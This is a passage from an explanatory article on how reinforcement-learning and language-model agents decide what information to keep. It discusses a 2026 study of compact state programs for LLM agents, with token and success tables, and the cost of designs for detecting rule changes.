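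Their list also includes working within fixed limits on storage, model size and computation, which favors keeping less. Meinert and colleagues warn that replaying all past experience or adding a separate model for every task can make an agent look stable while its use of these resources keeps growing. So keeping everything is not the goal either. If an agent has room for 100 of 1,000 features, and each is equally likely to matter next, there is only a 10% chance that it has kept the one that does.

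They describe their list as an opinionated guide to design, and they know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten properties. The list gives a reason to learn before reward arrives, but it doesn't measure how often doing so would help or show which features to choose.

### Compact states for language-model agents

Language-model agents face the same choice, and the amount they keep is easy to measure. They usually receive their whole history of observations and actions as text at every step, so each extra detail adds tokens, the units of text that a model processes. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) replaces this history with a short state, which a Python program updates after each step using the previous state, the latest action and the new observation.

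A language model writes and revises candidate programs, and an evolutionary search selects among them. A program is acceptable if the agent keeps at least 90% of its original success rate with fewer tokens than a simple starting program uses. The agent may act differently than before, and Chittepu and colleagues prove that this looser requirement allows a state at least as small as one that must preserve the agent's behaviour. It also gives the search more freedom to discard information that the current task doesn't need.

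They tested the programs on household tasks in ALFWorld, science tasks in ScienceWorld and a long navigation task in BabyAI, all of which describe the world in text. Some of the results, with success averaged over three runs, were:

| Task | Tokens per step, full history | Tokens per step, compact state | Success, full history | Success, compact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object and place it | 281 | 82 | 99% | 96% |
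| Heat an object and place it | 555 | 172 | 78% | 85% |
| Place two objects | 430 | 402 | 92% | 89% |
| Classify things (science) | 395 | 169 | 44% | 46% |
| Study forces (science) | 394 | 412 | 64% | 69% |

In BabyAI, the compact state reduced the average input from 3,967 tokens to 218. Across all the household and science tasks, success was 1.7 percentage points higher with compact states, which is not a clear difference (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). The selection of information mattered, because a window of recent steps with about the same number of tokens did 10 points worse than the compact state. For two objects and forces, the search found nothing much smaller than the last 40 steps.

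The programs discard a lot. The one for finding and placing an object records where the agent has searched, but not what else was there. Suppose the agent sees a knife in a drawer while looking for a mug, and someone then asks for the knife. The agent's state shows only that it has searched that drawer. An agent with the full history could go straight back to the drawer.

Chittepu and colleagues also hid parts of the state from the agent to find out which parts it needed. When they hid the record of which objects were already clean, success on the cleaning task fell from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. The agent had never mentioned this record in its reasoning, so how often an agent mentions a feature is a poor guide to whether it needs that feature.

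The programs also worked in rooms outside the search. With a different language model, Qwen-3.5-397B, success changed by an average of −1.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. But each program served one family of tasks, and Chittepu and colleagues did not test it on another family or change the rules during a task. The program for cooling objects also recognises requests to clean or heat them, so some programs may cover more than the task they were developed for.

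If the rules changed, the obvious way to recover would be to repeat the search. For finding and placing an object, the search used 2 million tokens to write and assess programs, and ran 768 trial episodes. The compact state saves 199 tokens per step, so it takes about 10,000 steps to save 2 million tokens, and longer if the tokens used in the trials are counted. The same calculation gives about 2,300 steps for BabyAI and 54,000 for placing two objects. If the rules change more often than that, the search uses more tokens than it saves.

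### Designs between keeping and dropping

An agent can act on a small state and still keep other information elsewhere. The main options protect against different changes:

| Design | Continuing cost | Changes it helps with | Changes it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw storage with a small policy state | About 12 MB per 1,000 uncompressed colour images of 64 × 64 pixels | A visible feature starts to affect rewards or movement | Silent changes |
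| Retained distractor branch | Training and running a second model | The same, if the branch has stored the feature | Silent changes and features the branch has lost |
| Running tests of ignored features | One score per feature, plus the means to read the features | A listed feature starts to affect rewards | Silent changes, unlisted features and untested combinations |
| Test presses | Reward given up during tests | Silent changes | Features that the agent does not record |

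Storing raw camera images takes little space if they are small, and it keeps distractions out of the policy's input. Recovery can still be slow because the encoder must relearn the feature. This option is easier for language-model agents, which could save the full history outside the model's input and search it only when the compact state fails. This would add no tokens in ordinary steps.

A distractor branch avoids retraining the encoder, but it can lower performance when there is nothing to filter out. With plain backgrounds, task informed abstractions scored 79 points less than Dreamer on average, or about 8% of the maximum return. The branch is most useful when distractions are common, because it then improves ordinary performance as well as recovery.

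Running tests of ignored features help most when the situation that matters is rare. If the lamp is red in only 1% of rounds, an agent that waits for its overall reward to fall needs about 20,000 rounds to notice the change and loses about 160 units of reward. Suppose the agent instead tests 1,000 ignored features by keeping a score for each, and each feature has a rare value that appears in 1% of rounds. Whenever a feature takes its rare value, the agent multiplies that feature's score by 9 if the round's outcome fits a reversal of the buttons and by 1/9 if it fits the old rule. It resets any score below 1 to 1.

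After the change, each red round adds an average of

0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats

to the logarithm of the lamp's score. An alarm threshold of 10 million keeps false alarms to at most one per million rounds on average across all the features. The lamp's score reaches this threshold after about nine red rounds, or 900 rounds in total, and the agent loses only about 7 units of reward. The policy can go on using the shape alone until then.

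None of this would reveal the new payoff of the third button, which the agent never presses. For that, the agent has to give up reward in tests. Suppose it tries the button once under each lamp colour every n rounds. Each test before the change costs 0.9, and after the change the agent loses 2.05 per round until it finds the payoff, which takes n/2 rounds on average. If one payoff is enough to learn from and changes come once in 10,000 rounds, the average cost per round is about

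1.8/n + 0.0001 × 2.05 × n/2

This is lowest, at 0.027, when the agent tests about every 130 rounds. Testing every 900 rounds would raise it to 0.094. The agent doesn't know the true rate of change, but a rough guess is good enough. If the agent believed changes were 16 times rarer than they are, it would test about every 530 rounds, which gives 0.058, roughly twice the minimum.
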